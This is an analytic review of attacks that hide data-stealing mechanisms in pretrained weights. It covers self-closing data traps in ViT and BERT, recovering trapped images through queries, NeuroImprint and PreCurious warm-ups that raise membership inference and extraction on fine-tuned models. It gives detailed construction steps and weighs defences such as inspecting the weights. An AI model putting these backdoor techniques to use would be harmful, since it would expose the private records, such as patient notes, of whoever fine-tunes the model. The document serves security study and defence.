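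In their first experiment, Feng and Tramèr used 10,000 images and batches of 64, so $p$ had to be above 0.0001 and far below about 0.016. Treating the images as independent, one can work out what different choices would do:

| Activation rate $p$ | Images expected to activate the trap | Chance that none does | Chance that the trap captures a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
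| 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | practically 0 | 28% |

With the chosen activation rate of 0.001 per image, each batch has a 93.8% chance of leaving the trap inactive, a 6.0% chance of containing exactly one image that activates it, and a 0.19% chance of containing two or more. About 3% of the batches that activate the trap therefore produce a mixture of images.

With 64 traps and ten classes, about six traps should receive a gradient with the wrong sign, and the other 58 should close properly. About two of those would hold a mixture, leaving roughly 56 with a single image each. Some of the 56 might hold the same image, because one image can activate several traps.

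A trap would capture its image after about 16 batches on average. The 20-epoch run has more than 3,100 batches, so the image has to remain intact through roughly 3,100 further updates.

The acceptable range for $p$ is wide when the dataset is much larger than a batch, so the attacker needs only a rough idea of how $w \cdot x$ is distributed. The experiments gave the attacker some advantage, because Feng and Tramèr calculated the thresholds from the victim's own fine-tuning data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. They let about ten images activate each trap, when one would have been enough, to imitate the error an attacker would make by estimating the thresholds from similar public data. This is a reasonable substitute if the public data really is similar. An attacker who badly misjudged the distribution would get traps that never activate or that store mixtures of examples.

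### The CIFAR-10 experiment

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Feng and Tramèr used a random 10,000 of the 50,000 training images and a three-layer network with 256 hidden units, 64 of them traps. They set the multiplier $a$ between 500 and 1,000 and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.05.

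Most of the recovered images looked the same as the originals. Planting the traps and reading them out took a few seconds on a laptop's processor.

The attack failed in the two ways expected from the mathematics. Some traps received a negative gradient, stayed open and were activated again many times in a later batch, which usually made their contents unrecoverable. Others closed properly but held two superimposed images from the same batch, though a viewer can sometimes make out both. As expected, fewer traps were unrecoverable on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

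To decide which recovered images were genuine, Feng and Tramèr recorded how strongly each training image activated each trap. They counted a match only if a single image had activated the trap strongly, using a cut-off they chose by experiment. This is stricter than looking for the most similar training image, which can produce false matches between pictures with the same background. A real attacker would not have this record, but would hardly need it for photographs.

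In the main experiment, each trap's weights $w$ pointed in a random direction, so the attacker could not choose which images the traps captured. An advantage of random directions is that different traps tend to respond to different images. In another test, Feng and Tramèr used real photographs from the CIFAR-10 test set as the weights. Each trap then tended to capture a training image that resembled its photograph, often with a very similar background. An attacker who wanted a certain kind of scan from a hospital could therefore improve the odds of capturing one by using a public example as the weights.

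The experiment shows that the mechanism works but gives little evidence of how dangerous it is, because nobody would download a three-layer network of this size for serious work. Failed traps also do less damage in small networks. A trap that fails to close in this one doesn't affect the weights used for the main task, but in a transformer it can ruin the whole model (see the next section).

### What changes when the victim uses Adam

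The division recovers the record exactly because stochastic gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Most people who fine-tune language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's update according to that weight's past gradients. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, point out that when a weight has no past gradients, its first update under Adam is roughly the learning rate times the sign of the gradient, so the size of the gradient is lost.

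In a trap that stores pixels, the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and are never negative, so the gradients for the weights that store non-black pixels all have the same sign. Adam would change all those weights by about the same amount, and the attacker would recover little more than a silhouette.

Text survives better because the vectors that represent words have both positive and negative entries, and the pattern of signs is often enough to identify the word. Shi and colleagues tested this with a federated attack called NeuroImprint, which also relies on updating each unit at most once. The malicious server gives each unit an activation function with both a lower and an upper limit, so that it responds only to a narrow range of inputs. It also supplies enough units for each record to have its own, rather than using units that close themselves. On news articles and question-answering passages,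 the recovered texts scored at least 0.98 out of 1 for similarity in meaning when the client used stochastic gradient descent, and from 0.67 to 0.93 with AdamW. The texts recovered with AdamW had many small words wrong, but the names and facts were mostly correct.

The choice of Adam is thus a partial defence for images and a weak one for text.

### Recovering a trapped image through queries

So far the attacker has had white-box access. Feng and Tramèr also recovered a CIFAR-10 image with black-box access, through an interface that returned the model's scores. They worked out the trap's weights from how the scores changed.

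The idea comes from research on model stealing. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, so as the input moves along a straight line, the output changes linearly except for kinks where a unit switches on or off. The inputs at these kinks are called critical points. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used them in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* to recover the weights of whole networks, one layer at a time.

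If the attacker sends the input $(0, c, 0)$ to the closed trap with weights $(-19, -89, -41)$ and bias $-100.5$, the unit's value is $-89c - 100.5$, which is positive only if $c$ is below about $-1.13$. Below that point the trap is active again, and the model's scores change steeply because the trap's output is multiplied by a large number. The attacker can find the exact point without trying many values of $c$. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that an attacker who knows there are two straight segments can work out each line and calculate where they cross.

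For input coordinate $i$, the critical point is

$$c_i = -\frac{b'}{w'_i},$$

where $w'$ and $b'$ are the trap's weights and bias after fine-tuning. The captured image makes up almost all of both, so $w'_i$ is roughly $-\eta g \hat{x}_i$ and $b'$ is roughly $-\eta g$. The unknown factor cancels, and the pixel value is approximately $-1/c_i$. In the example this gives 0.19, 0.89 and 0.41, against true values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The small errors come from the weights the trap started with.

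Feng and Tramèr say that each critical point takes two queries, which would make 6,144 for the 3,072 pixel values, and that the full attack takes under 10,000. Carlini and colleagues needed about three million queries to extract a network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden units. Recovering a trapped image is much easier because the attacker needs only first-layer weights and can tolerate small errors, and because the trap's large outgoing weight makes its kink stand out from those of the ordinary units.

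The attack has a requirement that most real services would not meet. All the critical points in the example are negative, at about −5.3, −1.1 and −2.5, and no photograph has negative pixel values. This follows from the design, since a properly closed trap is inactive on every valid image. The attacker therefore needs an interface that accepts arbitrary real numbers as input, and a service that takes ordinary image files doesn't. (Feng and Tramèr's membership inference attack avoids this difficulty. The attacker prepares a unit that responds only to one known record, then submits that record and checks whether the scores have changed. They use it to test DP-SGD, as the section on differential privacy explains.)

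Language models are harder to attack this way because their interfaces accept only tokens from a fixed list. The activation function is another obstacle. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth function, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that smooth activation functions have no critical points.

Work on model stealing has continued, but on small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the predicted label. It recovers almost all the units of networks with four and six hidden layers, each only 16 units wide. In November, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still described the method as one for fully connected ReLU networks. A hospital that serves a fine-tuned language model through an API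 probably faces little risk from this way of reading the traps if it keeps the weights private.

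## Data traps in image and text transformers

Feng and Tramèr also planted data traps in ViT-B/32, which classifies images, and BERT-base, which processes text. People download both transformers for practical use. Feng and Tramèr recovered whole images and sentences, but they needed much more engineering than in the three-layer network to keep the rest of the model usable.

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, called its features. In ViT-B/32, the tokens are 49 square patches of the image. Both models use 768 features per token and pass them through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer with 3,072 units then processes each token separately. Shortcut connections add each layer's input to its output. Layer normalisation rescales a token's features to mean 0 and variance 1. The victim's new output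 layer takes only the features of the class token as input. This is an extra token that the model adds to every input.

A trap like those in the previous section would fit into a feed-forward layer, but it would capture only one token. An attacker with 48 such traps might get one word from each of 48 patient notes.

Layer normalisation interferes with data traps because it divides every feature by the standard deviation of all 768 features. A strong signal from a trap therefore shrinks the features that the model needs for its real task. It also shrinks the trap's own gradient, which must be large for the trap to close.

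Both models use GELU where the earlier network used ReLU. GELU's output for negative inputs is small but not zero, so a trap never closes completely and still stores faint traces of later records.

Finally, the trap's signal must pass through many layers that the model also uses for its real task. If a trap fails to close, it keeps activating, and the resulting gradients can ruin the weights in those layers.

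### Making room for the traps

Feng and Tramèr started from benign pretrained models and shrank them to free space. They divided each token's features into three parts. The benign features do the model's normal work. The key features determine which traps a token activates and, in the image model, hold the data to capture. The activation features carry the traps' signals to the output layer.

| | ViT-B/32 | BERT-base |
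|---|---|---|
| Benign features | 448 | 512 |
| Key features | 256 | 192 |
| Activation features | 64 | 64 |
| Blocks that hold the traps and related parts | 3 | 2 |
| Blocks that pass the signal on | 8 | 9 |
| Blocks that prepare the output | 1 | 1 |

They freed whole blocks by discarding the last few blocks of the original model and moving the others up. The shrunken ViT performed poorly, so they trained it further on ImageNet before adding the traps, but BERT didn't need this extra training.

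The first part of the tampered network, the input module, fills in the key features. For images, it stores a greyscale copy of each patch, reduced from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8. A captured image therefore has 56 by 56 greyscale pixels, or 3,136 numbers, compared with 150,528 in the model's input. BERT needs no separate copy, because the benign features contain enough of each word's vector to identify the word.

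### Capturing one whole input

To capture a complete input, the attacker uses a group of traps, one for each position. All the traps in a group must respond to the same image or sentence, and each must respond only to the token at its own position, which the attacker achieves with two keys.

The position key is a list of numbers that is the same for every token at a given position. The attacker chooses the keys so that the dot product of a key with itself is large and the dot product of two different keys is small.

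The first attention layer computes the sequence key, which is the same for every token in one input and usually differs between inputs. The attacker zeroes the weights that normally make attention favour some tokens over others, so the layer averages all the tokens. *Decepticons*, the federated attack on text described earlier, labelled its sequences in a similar way.

Suppose a token at position $i$ has the position key $u^{(i)}$, and its input has the sequence key $s$. The trap for position $j$ computes

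$$h = \left(\theta\, u^{(j)} \cdot u^{(i)} + b_{\text{pos}}\right) + \left(w_{\text{seq}} \cdot s + b_{\text{seq}}\right),$$

where $\theta$ sets how strongly the position counts, $w_{\text{seq}}$ determines which inputs the group responds to, and the two $b$ terms are thresholds. For example, the first bracket might be 0 at the right position and −50 at any other, while the second ranges from −20 to 3 and is positive for only one input in a thousand. A token in the right position of a matching input can then give up to 3, which activates the trap. A token in the wrong position gives at most −47, however well its input matches.

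Each group sends its output to a single activation feature, so its traps share one gradient signal and close together.

This design limits how much an attacker can steal. The feed-forward layer's 3,072 units have room for 62 groups of 49 traps, so the attacker can recover at most 62 images. BERT has room for 64 texts of 48 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments. Patient notes are often much longer, and at 512 tokens, the most BERT accepts, the same layer would have room for only six texts.

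### From the trap to the output layer

After the traps comes the amplifier module, which multiplies their signal by a large number so that they close, as in the smaller network.

The erasure module then removes the key features. The model no longer needs them, and some are large enough to distort the benign features. In BERT, layer normalisation comes at the end of the block and can multiply the key features by zero. In the ViT, a shortcut connection carries them past each layer, so the attacker makes a feed-forward layer compute their negative. The shortcut adds this to the original features, and the two cancel.

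The propagation modules are the blocks that do the model's normal work. In the ViT, the attacker sets every weight in these blocks that is connected to the activation features to zero, and the shortcuts carry the trap's signal through unchanged. BERT normalises the features after each shortcut, which weakens the signal. Feng and Tramèr therefore made each block amplify the signal by roughly as much as normalisation would weaken it.

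In the last block, the output module uses the averaging trick again to gather all the tokens' activation features onto the class token. The victim's output layer takes these features as input along with the benign features.

### Correcting for layer normalisation and GELU

Feng and Tramèr needed several numerical corrections to make this work. The most important one makes layer normalisation behave almost like multiplication by a fixed number. Layer normalisation computes

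$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's features, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. The attacker adds a large constant $C$ to some of the features. If those are $m_R$ of the $m$ features and the other $m_L$ stay as they were, then

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\sqrt{m_L m_R}}{m}\, C.$$

Adding $C = 1{,}000$ to half the features makes $\sigma$ about 500 for every input, so the attacker can choose $\gamma$ to cancel the division by $\sigma$. The two groups of features then hardly affect each other, and a strong signal no longer shrinks its own gradient.

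A second correction helps the traps close. Unlike pixel values, features in a transformer can be negative, so the dot product of two inputs can be negative too. The attacker therefore adds large constants to features that the trap's starting weights ignore. This makes the dot product large and positive without changing which inputs activate the trap.

For GELU, the attacker scales up the trap's inputs, because GELU nearly matches ReLU far from zero. Scaling also magnifies gradients with the wrong sign, which open a trap further. To limit this effect, the amplifier ignores weak signals. Feng and Tramèr also set the activation thresholds loosely, so several inputs may activate the same trap. This blurs some captured records but makes the whole model less likely to break down.

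They could have avoided most of these corrections by replacing GELU with ReLU and changing the normalisation layers, but they worried that altering the architecture would make the attack too obvious. They did replace the tanh function in BERT's final pooling layer with ReLU "for convenience". They say this doesn't affect accuracy, but it probably helps the attack, because tanh levels off for large inputs and would pass back almost none of the gradient that closes the traps.

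### What the attack recovered

Feng and Tramèr fine-tuned the tampered ViT on two thirds of Caltech 101, a collection of 9,146 photographs in 101 categories. The attack recovered recognisable greyscale images, with slight differences in brightness between neighbouring patches. The paper shows these images but gives no success rate.

The text experiment used TREC, a set of 5,452 short questions, which BERT learned to sort into 50 types. Of the 16 reconstructions in the full list, 13 contain a complete training question. One exactly reproduces "what must a las vegas blackjack dealer do when he reaches 16?" Several have stray words at the end, such as "what causes rust? antarctica?", because a short question leaves some of the group's traps open to capture words from later questions. Of the other three, two came from traps that many questions had activated, and the third is a jumble. In the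 cleanest of several runs, 14 of the 16 reconstructions contained a complete question.

When the attacker supplied the output layer too, the attack also worked on a version of TREC with only six question types. Roughly two thirds of the 32 reconstructions contained a complete training question. Others were unreadable, including one that mostly repeated the words "followed" and "who".

Feng and Tramèr also tried a simpler version of the image attack that captures individual patches at 16 by 16 pixels and needs no keys. They say it could collect fragments from thousands of images. On a dataset of pet photographs, some captured patches showed a dog's face. If a hospital fine-tuned the model on scans, a patch might contain a patient's face or the name printed in the corner of a scan.

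The attack made the image model noticeably less accurate:

| Model fine-tuned on Caltech 101 | Test accuracy with GELU | Test accuracy with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT-B/32 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Shrunken model without traps | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Shrunken model with traps | 82.6% | about 68% |

With GELU, shrinking the model lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and adding the traps lowered it by another 8.7. The ReLU version lost far more accuracy, although ReLU makes the traps more reliable.

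The tampered BERT reached 78% accuracy on TREC with 50 question types. Feng and Tramèr give no figure for an untampered BERT on the same task, so the effect of the tampering on accuracy is unknown.

They reply that an attacker could make up for the lost accuracy by tampering with a larger, more capable model, or by tuning the model further before release. This is plausible, since 320 features are a much smaller share of a model with several thousand. But they tested neither idea, and a victim who compared the tampered model with others of the same size might still notice that it was worse.

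### How reliable the attack is

Feng and Tramèr report only fine-tuning runs in which the model stayed useful, so the published results are more favourable to the attacker than a real attempt would be. They argue that a victim whose run failed would presumably try again with different settings. That is fair, but they don't say how many runs failed, and a victim might switch to another model instead.

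They also reduced the risk of failure by using fewer groups of traps than there were classes. With $C$ classes, each group fails with probability $1/C$, as a single trap does, so the chance that all $k$ groups close is $(1 - 1/C)^k$. For 16 groups and 50 classes, this is about 72%. With the same 16 groups, the chance would be less than 0.2% for a hospital that sorts notes into three levels of urgency.

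Even when a trap in the ViT closes properly, the gradient from the captured image also changes the erasure module, which then no longer cancels the key features exactly. In Feng and Tramèr's example, the error is about 2% of the gradient's size. Since the attacker needs that gradient to be very large, a few such updates in quick succession could swamp the benign features. The sequence keys also drift during training, so some groups may stop responding to the inputs they were meant to capture.

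Other conditions also helped the attack. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the thresholds came from the victim's own data, and the victim updated all the weights with plain stochastic gradient descent. Dropout was off. The appendix gives the learning rate for the pretrained layers as 0.2 in one place and 0.0001 in another, which would make the experiment harder to repeat.

### LoRA, generative models and other optimisers

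As of December 2026, there appears to be no published version of the self-closing trap that works with LoRA, or with a generative language model, when the attacker sees only the finished weights.

LoRA is a serious obstacle. A trap planted in the original weights would store nothing, because LoRA freezes them. The LoRA matrices can't hold the traps either, since they lack the activation function that separates one input from another. (Sami and colleagues describe Feng and Tramèr's attacker as having access to the gradients, which is a mistake.)

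The closest extension is NeuroImprint, the federated attack by Shi and colleagues. It puts the capturing units in an extra adapter next to the model's embedding layer. The client trains this adapter in full but can use LoRA everywhere else. In that setting, the attack recovered 63% to 80% of one client's 800 records on models including Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B. This range includes results with both stochastic gradient descent and AdamW.

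NeuroImprint shows that units of this kind can capture text in generative models, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of preserving that text through further training. The client processed its 800 records in 16 batches of 50, so each record appeared only once before the server received the update. Because the units don't close after capturing a record, a record would probably activate its unit again over several epochs, and under AdamW the attacker could no longer reverse the updates so simply. A victim would also have to accept the attack's non-standard activation function along with the weights.

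In the experiments, a poor guess about the victim's data weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Shi and colleagues set their thresholds using separate data, sometimes of a different kind from the victim's. When the target was a set of questions about medical records, GPT-2 leaked 69% of them under stochastic gradient descent if the attacker had similar data, and 58% if the attacker had only questions about Wikipedia articles. In the worst pairing of datasets, the rate fell to 25%.

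Shi and colleagues also claim that NeuroImprint has no effect on the model's accuracy. Its adapter adds the same number to every feature of a token, and layer normalisation removes that number when it subtracts the mean. In their experiments, GPT-2's accuracy hardly changed. But Qwen2 and Llama use a form of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The argument is puzzling even for GPT-2, because an output with no effect on the loss would have a gradient of zero, and the units need a gradient to store anything.

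*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) argues that attacks through weights alone struggle to capture rare, random strings such as passwords. Data traps probably struggle with passwords because the attacker has no obvious way to make a trap activate only on a sentence that contains one. If a trap did capture such a sentence, it would store the password as easily as any other words.

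### Looking for traps in the weights

Data traps should be easier to find than most backdoors, because the attacker builds them by hand. In the tampered ViT, eight consecutive blocks contain large areas of exact zeros, and the first attention layer gives every token equal weight. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes methods that use only the weights to look for such differences between clean and backdoored models, though it covers backdoors in general.

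Shi and colleagues suggest checking adapters for repeated rows of weights and unusual biases, both of which NeuroImprint leaves behind. They expect that an attacker could disguise these signs only by making the attack less effective. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) says that rigorous analysis of the weights might also expose GradLock, a related attack in which a tampered training pipeline hides training data in the weights.

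These are suggestions, and no published study appears to have tested weight inspection on data traps. A victim, such as a hospital, has access to the model both before and after fine-tuning. A closed trap's weights have changed far more than those of its neighbours, so the victim could compare the two versions before sharing the model and look for a few units with extreme changes.

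## PreCurious: a starting point that makes the model memorise more

In PreCurious, the attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker chooses a starting point from which ordinary fine-tuning memorises more than usual. Once the victim has trained the model, the attacker runs ordinary privacy attacks on it. Unlike a data trap, which keeps a record in weights the attacker prepared for it, PreCurious doesn't store any records. It is also less precise, because it raises the risk for all the private records at once and the attacker can't single out one patient (the next section covers attacks that can). But it works with LoRA and with generative language models, and the attacker only needs to be able to query the finished model.

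The attacker needs loss values from the victim's API, an auxiliary dataset, and documentation that steers the victim's settings. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues split each collection of texts at random into three equal parts, one for the victim, one for the attacker and one for non-members. This was a generous setup because the attacker had as much text as the victim, from the same source. Notes from a different hospital, with its own templates and abbreviations, would probably be less useful to an attacker.

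### Why the stopping rule decides the strategy

Early in fine-tuning, a model mostly learns what the private records have in common, such as the layout of a discharge letter. This lowers its loss on all similar letters, including those outside the training set. After that, further training mainly teaches it the details of particular records. Liu and colleagues, borrowing a term from earlier research, call this the memorisation-only stage, and membership inference quickly gets easier once it begins.

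If the victim trains for a fixed number of epochs, the attacker wants the model to start memorising as early as possible. They can release a model that has already learned the domain, so that nearly all the victim's training goes into memorising the fine-tuning data.

Many people stop training when the model reaches a target score on held-out validation data. A model that already knows the domain would then stop after very few passes over the private records, so the attacker does better with a handicapped model that needs more passes to reach the target. Suppose an untampered model reaches a hospital's target after 5 epochs and a handicapped one after 15. The two models perform equally well, but the second has been trained on every note three times as often.

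Liu and colleagues checked this reasoning on GPT-2. They trained one copy on the attacker's emails for one epoch and another for five, then fine-tuned both on the victim's emails. The five-epoch copy leaked more when the two were compared after the same number of fine-tuning epochs, but the one-epoch copy leaked more when they were compared at equal validation performance.

So the attacker has to know which rule the victim will use, which is why the recommended configuration matters. The configuration only has to specify the kind of rule, and the victim still picks the number of epochs or the target score.

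### Warm-up, anti-freezing, weight scaling and rewinding

Warm-up is the basic way to speed up memorisation. The attacker fine-tunes all the weights of a benign model on the auxiliary dataset and releases the result. If the victim later adds LoRA matrices or adapters, these start from random values and take a few training steps to settle, but the rest of the model already fits the domain.

Anti-freezing is more aggressive and requires the attacker to know which fine-tuning method the victim will use. If the victim will train adapters, the attacker instead freezes randomly initialised adapters and trains the rest of the model. When the victim inserts new adapters, the combined model fits the domain almost from the first step. The victim's random values differ from the attacker's, but this made little difference in the experiments. The extra benefit is probably small for LoRA, because one of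 the two LoRA matrices usually starts at zero, so the pair initially has no effect.

Weight scaling slows fine-tuning for victims who stop at a target score. After adapting the model to the domain, the attacker multiplies some of the weights in its attention layers by 0.1. Attention compares each word with the others by multiplying two lists of numbers, so shrinking the weights behind both lists makes the resulting attention scores a hundred times smaller. If one word scored 5 and another 0, the model would give the first 99% of its attention. With scores of 0.05 and 0, it gives them 51% and 49%. Fine-tuning then needs extra passes over the data to repair the damage.

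The attacker could handicap a model more simply by adding random noise or by scaling the weights of an untouched GPT-2. But scaling an untouched model worked less well than scaling one already adapted to the domain. Scaling also depends heavily on knowing the victim's method, because it has to be applied to the weights next to the victim's trainable parts, and these differ between LoRA and adapters. The measured effect was also small. In the main test of weight scaling, on Enron emails with adapters, Liu and colleagues used the loss alone to spot members, and their results stayed within about ten percentage points of random guessing for every version of the model.

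Rewinding hides the tampering by restoring part of the altered model to its benign state. Liu and colleagues imagine a victim who has a trustworthy copy of GPT-2 and compares the two models on the private data before fine-tuning. One check measures how often a model completes the next ten tokens of a private email. Benign GPT-2 did this for 3.6% of the emails, the warmed-up model for 4.9%, and a version with its output layer rewound for 4.8%. The difference between the first two is small enough for most victims to overlook, and rewinding hardly reduced it.

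Rewinding can also weaken the attack more than Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their results for medical texts with adapters, membership inference was less accurate on the rewound model than on the benign one, although they say that the rewound model still leaks more.

### Results for membership inference

The experiments used Enron (emails from the energy company), PubMed (medical papers) and PTB (the Penn Treebank, used here as financial text). The victim fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs, using one of five methods.

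A membership inference attack scores each record, and the attacker labels every record beyond some cut-off as a member. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the attack's performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen non-member, so 50% is random guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The table compares fine-tuning from a benign start with fine-tuning from a warmed-up one. In both cases the attacker also had a reference model, explained below.

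| What the victim trains | Enron AUC, benign → tampered | PubMed AUC | PTB AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 91.6% → 96.5% | 98.9% → 99.99% | 93.4% → 99.99% |
| LoRA matrices | 76.0% → 93.8% | 86.6% → 94.1% | 85.3% → 99.9% |
| Adapters | 81.2% → 92.9% | 75.3% → 99.6% | 70.1% → 99.8% |
| Top layers | 57.3% → 96.6% | 56.6% → 98.8% | 68.2% → 99.3% |
| Bias terms only | 58.1% → 76.2% | 55.1% → 76.0% | 65.1% → 94.9% |

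Tampering made the attack more accurate in all fifteen cases. It did least when the victim trained all the weights, because the benign model already leaked so much. With LoRA and adapters it removed most of the protection that these methods had given. (Training only the top layers was among the safest choices from a benign start here, although the same paper elsewhere ranks it as the leakiest method.)

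Even when the AUC is high, an attacker may be able to confidently identify only a small share of members. With LoRA on Enron, the AUC rose from 76.0% to 93.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true-positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker found, rose from 3.1% to 17.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it rose from 0.30% to only 1.95%.

The paper's headline results use that stricter false-alarm rate. With adapters, the share of members found rose eightfold on Enron (from 0.30% to 2.40%), 36-fold on PTB (from 2.58% to 92.84%) and 131-fold on PubMed (from 0.52% to 68.33%). The Enron gain is weaker than it sounds because it involves few records. The Enron rates are all multiples of about 0.15%, which implies about 670 members in the test, so the attack went from finding 2 records to finding 16. With a similar number of non-members, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% allows no false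 alarms, and a single unusual non-member can greatly reduce the share of members found. This may have happened with GPT-2-large on PubMed, where the AUC was 98.3% but the attacker found only 0.05% of the members, apparently one record. The gains on PTB and PubMed with the small model are much more convincing because they involve hundreds of records.

LoRA fine-tuning from the tampered model gave a perplexity of 17.1 on held-out Enron emails, compared with 20.1 from the benign model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token, so lower is better. A hospital comparing candidate models would therefore have a good reason to choose the attacker's.

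### How much of the gain comes from the reference model

Some texts are easy for any language model to predict. A routine email disclaimer has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. The attacker corrects for this with a reference model that has never processed the private data, and accuses a record $x$ if

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}) < \gamma,$$

where $\theta$ is the victim's model, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\gamma$ is the cut-off. If a patient note has a loss of 100 under the victim's model and 130 under the reference, the victim's model knows it suspiciously well. A disclaimer with losses of 20 and 21 is merely easy.

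The tampering barely helped an attacker who didn't use a reference model. When the attacker used only the loss on models with adapters, the AUC on Enron was 55.0% from a benign start, 55.3% after one epoch of warm-up and 55.6% with anti-freezing. The gains on the other two datasets were about one percentage point at most.

An attacker with auxiliary data can also train a reference model without tampering with anything, so it matters how much of the improvement they could have had that way. Liu and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of starting model and reference model on Enron with adapters. The AUCs were:

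| Reference model | Benign start | Start warmed up for 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign GPT-2 | 50.6% | 50.9% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| Warmed up for 1 epoch | 81.2% | 89.1% | 77.9% | 61.0% |
| Warmed up for 4 epochs | 66.5% | 82.4% | 92.9% | 64.8% |
| Warmed up for 50 epochs | 49.5% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 51.4% |

From a benign start, the loss alone gives about 55%, and a good reference model raises this to 81.2%. The best tampered start raises it further to 92.9%. An attacker could therefore get roughly 70% of the total improvement without tampering with the victim's model.

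With the four-epoch reference model in every case, changing only the starting model still raises the AUC from 66.5% to 92.9%. The last column shows that the attack fails if the warm-up is too long, because after 50 epochs on the auxiliary data the model has overfitted to the wrong texts.

The best results come when the starting model is also the reference model, because the difference between the fine-tuned and reference models' losses then measures what fine-tuning changed. With a benign starting model, much of that change is general learning about emails, which lowers the loss for members and non-members alike and hides the memorisation. A warmed-up model has already done most of this general learning, so the remaining change is mainly memorisation.

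This also means that the attacker publishes the reference model, since Liu and colleagues describe the tampered model as both the trap and the reference. Anyone else who knew which model the hospital had started from could download it and run the same attack without any auxiliary data.

The comparison for larger models probably exaggerates the effect of tampering. On GPT-2-medium, with 345 million weights, the AUC on Enron rose from 58.1% to 84.3%, and on GPT-2-large, with 774 million, from 62.6% to 87.2%. Liu and colleagues gave both attackers the same reference model, with three epochs of warm-up, and the table above suggests that such a reference suits the tampered start far better than the benign one.

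The tampered start still leaked more than the benign one after Liu and colleagues deleted from the auxiliary data every sequence that also occurred in the private data. They ran this test because even a random split leaves many shared phrases, and that overlap could also have explained the attack's success. In the opposite test, they kept only the shared sequences, and even those made a useful warm-up.

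### What the attacker could extract

Every extraction experiment in the paper had the victim train with the clipping and noise of DP-SGD. There are no results for ordinary fine-tuning, so the figures below can't show how much text the attack extracts from a victim who takes no such precaution. (The section on differential privacy discusses what they say about DP itself.)

For untargeted extraction, Liu and colleagues had the model write 1,000 texts, each from an opening made of common phrases in the auxiliary data. They kept the 100 texts with the most suspicious membership scores and counted how many of the sequences in them also occurred in the private data. These are the results with the weaker of two noise settings:

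| Sequence length in tokens | Enron, benign start | Enron, tampered start | PTB, benign start | PTB, tampered start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.1% | 91.2% | 62.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 52.0% | 68.3% | 39.2% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 48.4% | 50.0% | 37.2% | 39.0% |
| 50 | 40.3% | 50.0% | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The largest gains are in fragments of two to five tokens, which reveal little. One of the paper's five-token examples is "Please give me a call". The Enron collection is full of legal disclaimers and automatic error messages that occur in both the private and auxiliary data, so a model warmed up on the auxiliary data could produce some of the longer matches without memorising anything private. The much stronger noise setting gave broadly similar figures, which also suggests that many of the matches came from the warm-up. On PTB, the tampered model did slightly worse at the longest length.

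Liu and colleagues also counted how often pieces of each private record appeared in the output. For records with few duplicates, which are normally the hardest to extract, the tampered starting point increased the count about tenfold. This is better evidence of a real increase, but it has the same weakness, because a piece of a private record may still be an ordinary phrase.

Targeted extraction is more worrying. The targets were phone numbers and email addresses. The experimenters measured success by exposure, a metric from earlier work on memorisation. If $R$ is the set of all possible secrets in the right format, and the model ranks the true one in position $r$ by how well it predicts it, then

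$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 r.$$

There are $10^{10}$ possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a number ranked first has an exposure of about 33. A number ranked thousandth has an exposure of about 23, and the attacker would still need many guesses to find it. For ten letters of an email address, the maximum exposure is about 47.

Ranking 141 trillion candidate addresses one by one is impractical, so Liu and colleagues estimated each rank from the statistical distribution of the model's perplexities. The resulting exposure estimates can exceed the true maximum of 47.0, and the researchers counted a secret as extracted only if its estimate did. Three email addresses met this test after fine-tuning from the tampered starting model, with estimated exposures of 47.2, 51.3 and 58.5, while no secret met it after fine-tuning from the benign one.

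Three addresses is a small sample, and one only just reached the threshold. Exposure also measures how highly the model ranks a secret that the experimenter already knows, whereas a real attacker would have to find it by searching through the API. Still, each address appeared only three to five times in the private data, and the victim was training with very strong noise.

### The risk in a sanitised dataset

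The targeted attack used much better auxiliary data than the paper's other experiments. The attacker had the victim's own emails, with the phone numbers and addresses masked, rather than separate emails from the same company.

This could happen in medicine, where institutions release de-identified records for research. Suppose a hospital publishes its patient notes with every name and phone number removed. The attacker warms up a model on them and offers it as a model for clinical notes. Later the hospital fine-tunes this model on the original notes. The model has already learned nearly all of the text, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it the missing names and phone numbers.

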